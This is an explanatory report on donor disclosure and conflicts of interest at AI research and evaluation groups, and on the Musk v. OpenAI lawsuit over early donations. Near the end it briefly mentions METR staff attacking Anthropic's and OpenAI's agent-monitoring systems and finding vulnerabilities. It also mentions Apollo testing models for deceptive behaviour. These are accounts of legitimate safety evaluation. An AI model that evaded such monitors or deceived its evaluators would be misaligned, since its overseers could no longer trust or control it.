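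Returning a donation is harder than refusing one, because once trustees accept it, it belongs to the charity. They then need a legal power to give it away again, sometimes with the Commission's consent, and embarrassment about the donor is not enough. The guidance covers how trustees decide but doesn't require them to publish their decisions. British charities also don't have to name ordinary donors in their accounts, although they must generally report the total given by trustees and people connected to them.

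### What organisations publish by choice

Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold for listing donors is fourteen times the basic threshold for Schedule B, but Epoch publishes the names. It may also leave out paid engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, which matters because of the dispute over its contract with OpenAI.

Epoch is also unusually open about its investments. It says that its semiconductor and AI stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, and that gains would give it more money "in scenarios when our work matters most". This is a sensible hedge, since a group that studies AI may need to grow quickly if AI does. But Epoch also stands to gain if investors become more optimistic about AI, and its data could influence them. Epoch doesn't say on its funders page which stocks it owns or how much they are worth,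 so readers can't judge the size of the conflict.

MATS publishes more documents than most such organisations. Its page links to its conflict of interest policy, whistleblower policy, bylaws and application for tax exemption, and gives the exact dates of most gifts. Federal law requires a charity to show its exemption application on request, but MATS chose to publish the policies. The only annual return on the page, for 2023, is a Form 990-N, an electronic postcard for very small charities that contains no financial detail. Another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, was MATS's fiscal sponsor before 2024, so readers have to look there for earlier gifts.

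The page also lists in-kind gifts from AI companies, which most organisations mention only in general terms. OpenAI gave an estimated $120,000 of access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex in March 2026, Google gave $100,000 in credits in November 2025, and Anthropic gave $35,000 in credits in late 2024. These gifts are far smaller than Coefficient's grants. However, MATS attributes $50,000 to Schwab Charitable and $44,000 to Vanguard Charitable, both sponsors of donor-advised funds, without naming the people who recommended the grants.

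Some organisations emphasise whose money they refuse. The AI Now Institute, which takes no corporate money, lists the foundations that support it. It says that its funding is generally not earmarked for particular projects and that it doesn't let funders dictate its research areas or findings. Readers can look up the size of a grant with the funder. The Ford Foundation records $1,015,000 for AI Now, approved in November 2025, for general support and strengthening the institution. Refusing corporate money removes an obvious conflict, but AI Now still has to satisfy the foundations that fund it, and they also have views on technology companies.

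Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, has accepted corporate money and names the companies. Its *Funder list* includes Microsoft as a 2016 supporter, but the first entry for that year is "Anonymous". No law stops an organisation from leaving a donor's name out of a voluntary list, and an outsider can't tell whether the anonymous gift was larger than Microsoft's.

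### How METR changed its rules on gifts

When METR still accepted limited gifts from AI company employees, it published an appeal for donations, *FYI*. It explained that it needed money to compete for staff with AI companies, where pay was rising rapidly. It also admitted that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave employee gifts and free access to models as examples.

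METR's old rule would have barred a company's chief executive from funding it but allowed ordinary employees, as a group, to provide up to 49% of its budget. Many of those employees own shares in their employer. An evaluator that lost 49% of its income after a critical report would be in serious trouble, whether or not the donors had coordinated. METR's current ban removes this risk. It also costs METR more in donations than it would have a few years ago, since the same employees may soon have much more to give away.

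Like donor-advised funds, METR's use of a donation website makes the ban hard to enforce. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it asks most donors to give through Every.org, which passes the money on in batches, so METR has to rely on donors' honesty and whatever details it can get about them. The wording on its donation page also doesn't mention former employees with shares or outside investors, who may have just as much to gain from a favourable report.

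If METR cannot remove a conflict, it promises to disclose the conflict in the assessment concerned. This is more useful than a general statement on a website, because someone reading about a particular company's model wants to know about conflicts involving that company.

### What each safeguard can stop

Recusal means that a person with a conflict steps aside from a decision. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company. This works well if one researcher owns shares and her colleagues do not. It can't fix a conflict that affects the whole institution, because nobody would be left to take over.

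Evaluators need separate rules for payment. Apollo asks companies to pay a fair market price for its evaluations. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Both approaches prevent a company from paying for a particular answer, but Apollo still has to keep customers who can go elsewhere next time, and METR has to keep its donors.

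**Donor caps** limit how much of an organisation's income may come from one source. No other safeguard here reduces dependence directly, but caps can be extremely expensive. Epoch would have had to raise another $45.6 million elsewhere, or turn down about the same amount from Coefficient, to bring Coefficient's share of its listed gifts down to half. A young laboratory with one willing funder would probably have to stay very small. Caps make more sense for an established evaluator with several offers, or as a target to reach over some years. They also don't limit the combined share of donors who made their money from the same company, unless the organisation counts those donors together.

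**Editorial independence clauses** give researchers the final say over what they publish, but the details matter. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could require METR to remove sensitive information, and METR could indicate that it had done so. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses in an appendix that Anthropic could also veto the whole review.

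Anthropic used neither power. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate to support it, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish this criticism is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show what a company would do with a review that found a serious danger. METR had some protection because it could say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future companies to be able to request only redactions, which would be a considerable improvement.

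**Gift acceptance policies** set out in advance which gifts an organisation takes and who decides. The IRS asks about them on Schedule M of Form 990, but only charities with enough non-cash gifts to file that schedule have to answer. The question also covers only unusual gifts, such as land or private shares, and not unusual donors. A written policy helps most when a director who has salaries to pay is offered a large gift and wants to accept it. The policy can require the board to decide and require checks on where the money came from. It will not catch a donor whose fraud is still undiscovered, so the policy also needs to specify what happens if the fraud comes to light after the organisation has spent the money.

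AI companies have also begun to set standards for their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published when the company gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't remove the less direct conflict created when an evaluator's donor owns shares in that company.

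### Donor privacy and the case for openness

The case for donor privacy in American law goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, whose members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In the *Bonta* litigation, the trial court heard evidence of threats against people associated with the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Donors who made their money in cryptocurrency, like several of MIRI's, have another reason to stay anonymous, because criminals have kidnapped people known to hold large amounts of it.

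Donors to groups that criticise AI companies may also worry about how the companies will react. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plans, seeking information about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. The groups saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate them. A small nonprofit can spend a large part of its budget on lawyers to respond to a subpoena, and a donor who reads about this may decide to support something else.

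The episode also supports the case for disclosure. If a company's rival were secretly paying for criticism of it, readers would want to know. A group that already published its main donors could have answered much of OpenAI's question by sending a link, although publishing the list would also have exposed everyone on it to other companies with grievances.

The argument for secrecy is weaker when the recipient knows who the donor is. If even the staff don't know the donor's name, the gift creates little pressure to please anyone. Usually, though, the director knows who the donor is but the public doesn't. The donor can then influence the work as much as a named donor could, and readers can't take that influence into account.

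Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, doesn't have to name its donors because it is a 501(c)(4) organisation. It passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose who gives to them. Its one publicly known donor, Anthropic, gave $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out, and voters can't find out who they are. The group declined to discuss its donors.

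Transformer finds this hard to reconcile with Public First Action's campaign for "Accountability and Transparency" from AI companies. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, names all of its donors, who include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, though it also funds a group that does not. One of Public First Action's backers told Transformer that its arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in American politics, but that is a weak defence. The case for openness is stronger here than for a research laboratory, because the money paid for election campaigns, and the super PACs would have had to name the donors by law if they had given directly.

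A research organisation can often give readers most of the information they need without naming its donors. It could publish the share of its income that comes from its largest donor and state whether that donor has a stake in an AI company. MIRI does part of this by describing anonymous donors as Ethereum investors, which at least identifies the source of their wealth. Readers still have to trust the organisation's description, so this approach works better for a theory group than for an evaluator that wants governments to rely on its reports.

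### The compulsory register in medicine

In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, so recipients don't decide what to disclose. The government publishes the payments in a searchable database called Open Payments. The threshold for a single payment began at $10 and rises with inflation, so even a modest lunch can be listed. The database also covers research funding and doctors' ownership stakes in these companies. Companies that fail to report can be fined.

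The main advantage of this system is that the payer does the reporting. A journal editor or patient can compare a doctor's own account with the company's, and may find payments the doctor forgot or chose to leave out. In AI, MATS's list of free credits exists only because MATS chooses to keep one. If AI companies had to file similar reports, outsiders could look up the value of the tokens these companies give METR and the fees they pay Epoch, neither of which is public now.

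An AI equivalent of Open Payments, the medical register, would miss much of the money in this field because Open Payments covers companies, not philanthropists. It would leave out Coefficient's grants to Epoch and an Anthropic engineer's gift through a donor-advised fund. To include those, a law would have to require private donors to disclose their identities or their shareholdings, and it would have to overcome the objections that defeated California's rule in *Bonta*.

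## OpenAI's early donors in the record of Musk v. OpenAI

A charity can keep its donors' names private, but a court can make it hand over records in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a founder and early donor of OpenAI, sued the organisation and two of his co-founders in 2024. The case, formally *Musk v. Altman*, brought out emails, private notes and payment records from the years when OpenAI depended on donations. Most of the writers didn't expect outsiders to read these documents, so they are franker than a funders page. The record is incomplete, though, because each side's lawyers chose the passages that helped their client, and the amount each donor gave is blacked out in the public copy of OpenAI's main filing.

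### A billion dollars announced, $133 million received

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Its stated purpose was to fund AI research that would benefit the public, not to enrich anyone.

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk urged them to announce a "$1B funding commitment" and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". When OpenAI launched, it announced that donors had committed $1 billion. It named Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Jessica Livingston of the start-up investor Y Combinator, along with Amazon Web Services, the software company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm.

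In a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the $1 billion announced. The announced sum was therefore a poor guide to how much money OpenAI had. The donors had not necessarily broken their word, since the announcement also said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years.

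Musk gave about $38 million, or 29% of what OpenAI received. The details are in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. He paid $5 million a quarter for part of 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million to rent OpenAI's offices until September 2020. His total was more than the $30 million over five years that Altman had asked him for in 2015, but a small part of what he had offered by email. Everyone else gave about $95 million, so that offer, taken literally, would have required Musk to provide the other $905 million of a $1 billion total.

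Figures for Musk's gifts varied before the trial. His lawyer put them at about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025), while The Republic reported $40 million and four Tesla cars. OpenAI gave the cars as bonuses to four employees Musk had picked. Press figures for the largest known gift to an AI nonprofit of that period could be off by $7 million, so totals for less famous donors deserve some caution too.

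OpenAI also received in-kind support. In 2016 Microsoft gave it discounted computing power in exchange for being named a sponsor. Three years later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new business, so the sponsorship may have begun OpenAI's most important commercial relationship.

### The board seat that came with $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. If it paid on schedule, its grant made up more than a fifth of all the gifts OpenAI had received by 2020, and Open Philanthropy and Musk together had given about half.

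The grant was for general support, but Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, also joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, not the extra funding. This is an unusually clear case of a donor using a gift to gain a say in how a laboratory is run.

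The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. By the medical definition this was a serious conflict of interest, since the head of the grantmaker had close personal reasons to think well of the people he was funding. This doesn't mean the grant was a bad one. Karnofsky's advisers may have understood OpenAI better than strangers could have, and in 2017 few people knew the field without having friends in it.

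Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this, which no law required. Disclosure let readers discount its praise of OpenAI, but it did not give the decision to someone without these ties. A disclosure made at the time of a grant can also go out of date long before the grant stops having effects. The conflict here changed after the page was published, when Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

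### Musk as donor, director and head of Tesla

Musk had more power over OpenAI than most large donors have over a charity. He co-chaired it with Altman and was one of its biggest funders. He also ran Tesla, which was developing self-driving cars and needed the same kind of researchers as OpenAI. In June 2017 Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to lead its work on computer vision. According to trial testimony, OpenAI also lent researchers to Tesla.

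Lending staff to a director's company creates a conflict of interest, because the director gains if the charity charges too little. A charity can do it properly if the company pays a fair price and the other directors approve the terms. But OpenAI's other directors would have been negotiating with Musk while he was giving the charity $5 million a quarter. OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a rival business gave him "unclean hands", a legal doctrine that can bar a claim by someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. The jury did not have to decide whether that defence applied.

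By 2017 the founders agreed that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted, but they disagreed about what to do instead. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by The Decoder, Musk wanted a majority of the shares in a new company, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive. He withheld his funding during the talks, and another backer (Hoffman, by OpenAI's account) covered salaries and running costs. Musk also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", with Tesla's revenue paying for the research.

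Musk's side says he insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a philanthropic project. In September 2017 he wrote to the others that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying, because otherwise he would be "a fool" providing free money for their start-up. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk may have both cared about the mission and wanted control, and the emails do not show which mattered more to him.

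Altman testified that no one person should control artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI OpenAI hoped to build, however good their intentions. He said he felt Musk had "abandoned us", as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Whatever Musk's motives, OpenAI had counted on his quarterly payments and suddenly had to find the money elsewhere during an argument about who would run the laboratory.

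Paying OpenAI's rent gave Musk some influence even after his quarterly payments stopped. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI could not become a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and then, "i'm just thinking about the office and we're in the office". He seems to have been worried about a fight with Musk, who was paying for the office. People rarely write down such worries, and a grant database would record the same payments only as $12.7 million of support. Musk left the board in February 2018 but paid just under $10 million more in rent.

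### The conflicts on the receiving side

In the notes, Brockman also considered his own finances, asking himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after assuring Musk that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. At the trial, Brockman valued his stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion.

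These lines look terrible, but they come from a journal in which Brockman was arguing with himself. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of picking snippets that tell a different story in context, and pointed to 2017 remarks in which he discussed moving from a nonprofit to a company. The notes are good evidence that Brockman had a secondary interest, but weaker evidence that it determined what OpenAI did, since OpenAI did need more capital and Musk agreed at the time.

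Some donors also became investors. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, Altman told Musk that "Reid and Vinod" had led the first round of investment, referring to Reid Hoffman, who had backed the nonprofit, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. A donor who becomes an investor gains a financial interest in the business's success.

When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about Altman's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered in an email whether the big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

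### When a gift becomes a trust

Musk's main claim was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. A trust exists when one person holds property that must be used for someone else's benefit or for a set purpose. Under the California cases that Gonzalez Rogers applied, a charitable trust needs a donor who shows an intention to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. The donor does not have to use the word "trust".

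The difficult issue was the purpose of the donations. If a donor gives a laboratory $1 million "for your work", the laboratory can spend it on anything within its charitable mission, and in OpenAI's view no separate trust exists. If she gives the money for a public database of AI failures that must remain free to use, the gift is restricted and the laboratory holds it on trust for that purpose. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the standard American summary of trust law, illustrates the distinction with a hospital. A gift for the hospital's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to the hospital for medical research does.

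OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were unrestricted. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations from him, and he had access to them and had not objected. The conditions his lawyers named were the same commitments OpenAI had made to everyone in its founding documents. OpenAI reasoned that if repeating a charity's mission were enough to restrict a gift, every gift would be restricted. In closing arguments, its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the money came without conditions, so Musk had no trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

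Musk replied that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source, publishing its technology for others to use. His evidence included messages from 2015. When Altman asked for money, Musk answered that they had to discuss governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and spread it widely.

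These messages show that the structure mattered to Musk, and that Altman knew it. They don't specify what would happen to the money if OpenAI changed its structure. At a hearing in 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why anyone would hand over tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer answered that the relationship was "built on trust". Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring that March.

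Her January 2026 ruling was more favorable to Musk. She decided that a condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does, just as a gift for medical research can restrict a research hospital. She left the factual dispute over whether Musk had attached his two conditions for trial.

The defence also said that OpenAI had long ago spent Musk's money on expenses such as rent and salaries, leaving nothing that a court could order it to use differently. Musk's lawyers answered that the money had paid for research, and that OpenAI had since moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all of its employees, into the for-profit arm. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. That figure depends on how much of OpenAI's success is credited to its first few years, before it released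 ChatGPT and raised nearly all of its capital. The jury reached its verdict before the judge could weigh the estimate.

### Who is allowed to enforce it

In most cases a disappointed donor cannot sue. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that someone who dislikes what a charity does with a gift can usually do no more than stop giving. The state attorney general enforces the charity's duties on behalf of the public. The rule protects charities from having to defend every decision against every past donor.

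There are exceptions. In *Holt* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, to sue as well, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. The second edition of the *Restatement*, from 1959, excluded donors who had no such interest, but the current edition lists the donor who created a trust among those who may enforce it.

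OpenAI said that California had never adopted this change and that a donor could sue only if the money would return to the donor when the charity broke the terms of the gift. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, relying on a 2005 case in which a donor had endowed a professorship in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If the university failed to meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school, not back to the donor, but the court still let the donor sue.

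OpenAI also argued that Musk could not enforce any trust because his donations had passed through other organisations, an argument that could affect many AI nonprofits. He gave first through Y Combinator's charity, which acted as fiscal sponsor until OpenAI had its own charity status, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. OpenAI argued that once he had taken his tax deduction, the money and the right to enforce any trust belonged to those organisations. It cited *Pinkert v. Schwab*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's suit over the fees that Schwab charged his fund.

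The judge thought this read *Pinkert* too broadly. The plaintiff in that case was complaining about fees, while Musk had used his right to recommend a grant and was suing the charity that received it. She wrote that much of the law on charitable trusts would go unenforced if using an intermediary ended a donor's rights. Her reasoning matters for a field where so much money comes through donor-advised funds, although other courts do not have to follow one district judge. It is also fair to ask why a donor who got a tax deduction by giving up control of his money should be able to sue over how it is used.

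Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused.

### The verdict on timing

By the time the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, Musk had reduced his case against OpenAI to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit. He wanted the court to return up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit structure. Nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence, but their role was only advisory because the judge decides claims of this kind.

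On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and he had filed on 5 August 2024. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021.

The table lists the main events that each side could use.

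| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that his co-founders are tricking him, and stops his quarterly gifts |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit arm |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit arm, with a cap on investors' returns; Musk asks Altman to state that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
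| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI, and makes his last rent payment |
| 5 August 2021 | Earliest date on which he could have learned of the conduct and still have sued in time |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the suit |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually. Altman had assured him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", and nobody had told him how high the cap on their returns was or how much the nonprofit had transferred. He said he understood the full situation only when the 2023 deal was made. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), his side also argued that the breach was incomplete until that deal removed the cap. The public comment from 2020 was a serious problem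 for this account, because if Musk already thought a company had captured a charity he founded, he had reason to ask questions then.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench, along with the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, and adopted the jury's finding in a written order two days later. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it, so the case does not establish whether OpenAI betrayed its donors.

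Musk promised to appeal. A losing party normally has to wait until the court has dealt with the whole case, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, so he asked for a separate final judgment on the donations. By mid-August 2026 the court had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge had meanwhile appointed a mediator to try to settle all the claims together. An appeal would be hard to win because higher courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge had said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

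### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had already obtained some of what Musk wanted, without having to prove that they had given OpenAI anything. Both could object to OpenAI's plans because it is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California. In late 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices.

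In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a revised plan to restructure OpenAI to go ahead. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Those directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of major changes in governance.

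These terms protect the public's interest in OpenAI's assets. They did not restore either condition that Musk said he had attached to his donations, since most of the research now happens in a company and OpenAI's leading models are not open source. An attorney general can also accept a compromise that a particular donor would have refused. The officials negotiated before the trial, so they did not see hostile lawyers test Brockman's notes, but they acted while the restructuring could still be changed. Musk's case reached a jury about seven months after the restructuring was completed.

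### Two readings for donors

Musk said after the verdict that the court had ruled on "a calendar technicality" and set a precedent "to loot charities" that would discourage giving. His lawyer Steven Molo had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. On this view, founders can collect tax-deductible gifts for a public cause, build something valuable, move it into a company and keep shares in it, as long as they do so slowly enough that no donor sues in time.

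William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision substantive and said that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk had started a for-profit AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI also denied that anyone had stripped the charity of its assets. By the time of the trial, its foundation held a stake worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), which makes the foundation one of the richest nonprofits in the world. That stake might pay for more charitable work than the $133 million in gifts ever could have.

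Musk is wrong about the precedent, because a jury's finding about what he knew by 2021 gives other courts no guidance on whether a charity may convert itself into a business. The January 2026 ruling, which did address the law, favoured donors and would let some of them sue even when they had given through an intermediary. But OpenAI's answer about the size of the foundation does not address part of his complaint. A donor who paid for open research by a body without owners did not ask for a very large endowment instead, and the people who made that exchange became extremely rich from it.

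The time limit makes it hard for donors to sue when an organisation changes gradually. In 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the business and investors' returns were capped, so a donor who sued then might have been told that nothing had gone wrong yet. Waiting until the change was unmistakable would have been too late. Most donors would also be reluctant to sue a charity they still hoped would do good.

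Giving donors more power to sue has a drawback, which Musk's case illustrates. The court in *Holt* warned about "harassing litigation" against charities, and a donor who owns a rival company has a strong motive for it. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was complaining about the dangers of a for-profit AI company while building one. A laboratory may also hesitate to antagonise a founder who can take it to court for years, which would worsen the original conflict of interest.

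A donor who cares about a laboratory's structure would do better to write the condition into the gift, as the donor of the surgery professorship did. The agreement could require the laboratory to remain a nonprofit for a set number of years, report any transfer of staff or intellectual property, and send the unspent money to a different charity if it breaks the terms. The donor would then not profit from enforcing the agreement, and the laboratory would know the terms before accepting the money.

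## Evaluators and benchmark makers whose funders have a stake in AI

A donor with shares in an AI company could lose money if an evaluator it funds publishes a damaging report about that company. Critics have raised this concern about METR and Redwood Research, which both examine AI companies' safety work. Epoch AI had a more direct conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid it to write a mathematics test and then advertised its own model's score on the test.

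### Kevin Bass's charge against METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. He suggested METR for the role. Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack author, published a long post on X calling for a congressional investigation. Protos reported that the post drew nearly 5 million views, but did not check Bass's claims.

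Bass argues that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He says Moskovitz put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into Good Ventures, where they make up most of the portfolio. He calls Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of a network of groups that includes METR and the organisations that support it. In his view, many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, so METR cannot publish anything that would seriously hurt the company without endangering its own funding.

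METR takes no money from AI companies and no fee for its risk assessments, so the claim that it is on their payroll is literally false. The more serious claim is that METR is financially tied to Anthropic through Moskovitz's foundation. This is true only if the foundation owns a lot of Anthropic stock and METR depends on the foundation.

### What Moskovitz's foundation owns

Bass's claim about who holds the Anthropic shares is fairly well supported. Moskovitz has said they are "entirely in our foundation", which most naturally means Good Ventures, although its latest available tax return does not list Anthropic by name. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, objected that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. His correction is fair but changes little, because Coefficient advises Good Ventures on its grants.

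The value of the stake is much less certain. Protos reports that Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and later wrote that the donated holding could be as much as 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and 0.8% of that is $7.7 billion. Bass almost certainly got his figure this way, so he has presented an upper limit as the actual value. A 0.4% stake would have been worth $3.9 billion.

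By a rough calculation, Bass was probably wrong that the shares were most of the portfolio when he wrote, even on the highest estimate of the stake, but he could be right now. Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion in assets. If $0.5 billion of this was Anthropic stock that has since risen to $7.7 billion, and everything else has kept its value, Good Ventures would have $17.3 billion, with 45% of it in Anthropic. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's later stock market debut, a 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion, or 56% of the total. These percentages would be lower if Good Ventures has sold any shares.

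### Who pays METR

METR lists neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters, which is the bigger problem for Bass. The list is incomplete, so METR may still get money from them. But it would be odd for METR to thank individual donors by name and leave out a foundation that paid for most of its work.

Moskovitz's money probably helped METR at the beginning. METR started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The grant records do not show how the centre divided that money between the evaluation team and its theoretical research. The team became a separate organisation in December 2023.

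In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, more than five times its contributions for the whole of 2024. Protos doubled the figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which is misleading because donors may have committed the money over several years. A better complaint than Bass's is that outsiders can't tell how much of the $71 million comes from people with shares in AI companies.

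METR does have a documented link to Anthropic's investors, through Tallinn. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors in the company. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR in 2025. Even if METR earned all the matching money included in that sum, the total would be about 4% of METR's 2024 contributions and less than 1% of the $71 million. That is too little to give METR much reason to protect Tallinn's investment.

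Tallinn has accepted that someone who worries about AI can fairly be criticised for investing in it. He rejects the suggestion that AI would have arrived much later without his money. The size of his Anthropic stake is not public.

Schmidt Sciences also appears on METR's list, without an amount. Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz also joined. METR's conflict of interest policy, as Protos quotes it, commits METR to seek "broad and independent funders". Having many donors offers less protection than it appears to if several of them own shares in the same company.

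Bass also points to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. Coefficient's database lists two grants to Tarbell totalling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. Tarbell doesn't test models, however, and its reliance on Coefficient isn't evidence that METR relies on Coefficient too.

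### Whether METR goes easy on Anthropic

Bass argues both that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic and that alarm about AI helps Anthropic, by building hype for its models and support for regulation that would suit it. Either a reassuring or a frightening report from METR could then be read as serving Anthropic, so no report could count against the theory. A testable version would be that METR is alarming about AI in general but lenient towards Anthropic.

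METR's published work gives little support to the idea that it is a lenient reviewer. In its May 2026 review, it found that Anthropic's evidence on the risks of automated research was inadequate. METR (2026) published two versions of that review, one based on the report as Anthropic first sent it and the other taking account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make. It recommended that readers use the first, whereas a lenient reviewer would have preferred the second.

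METR has also run similar exercises at Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October another METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and also found several. METR published both results.

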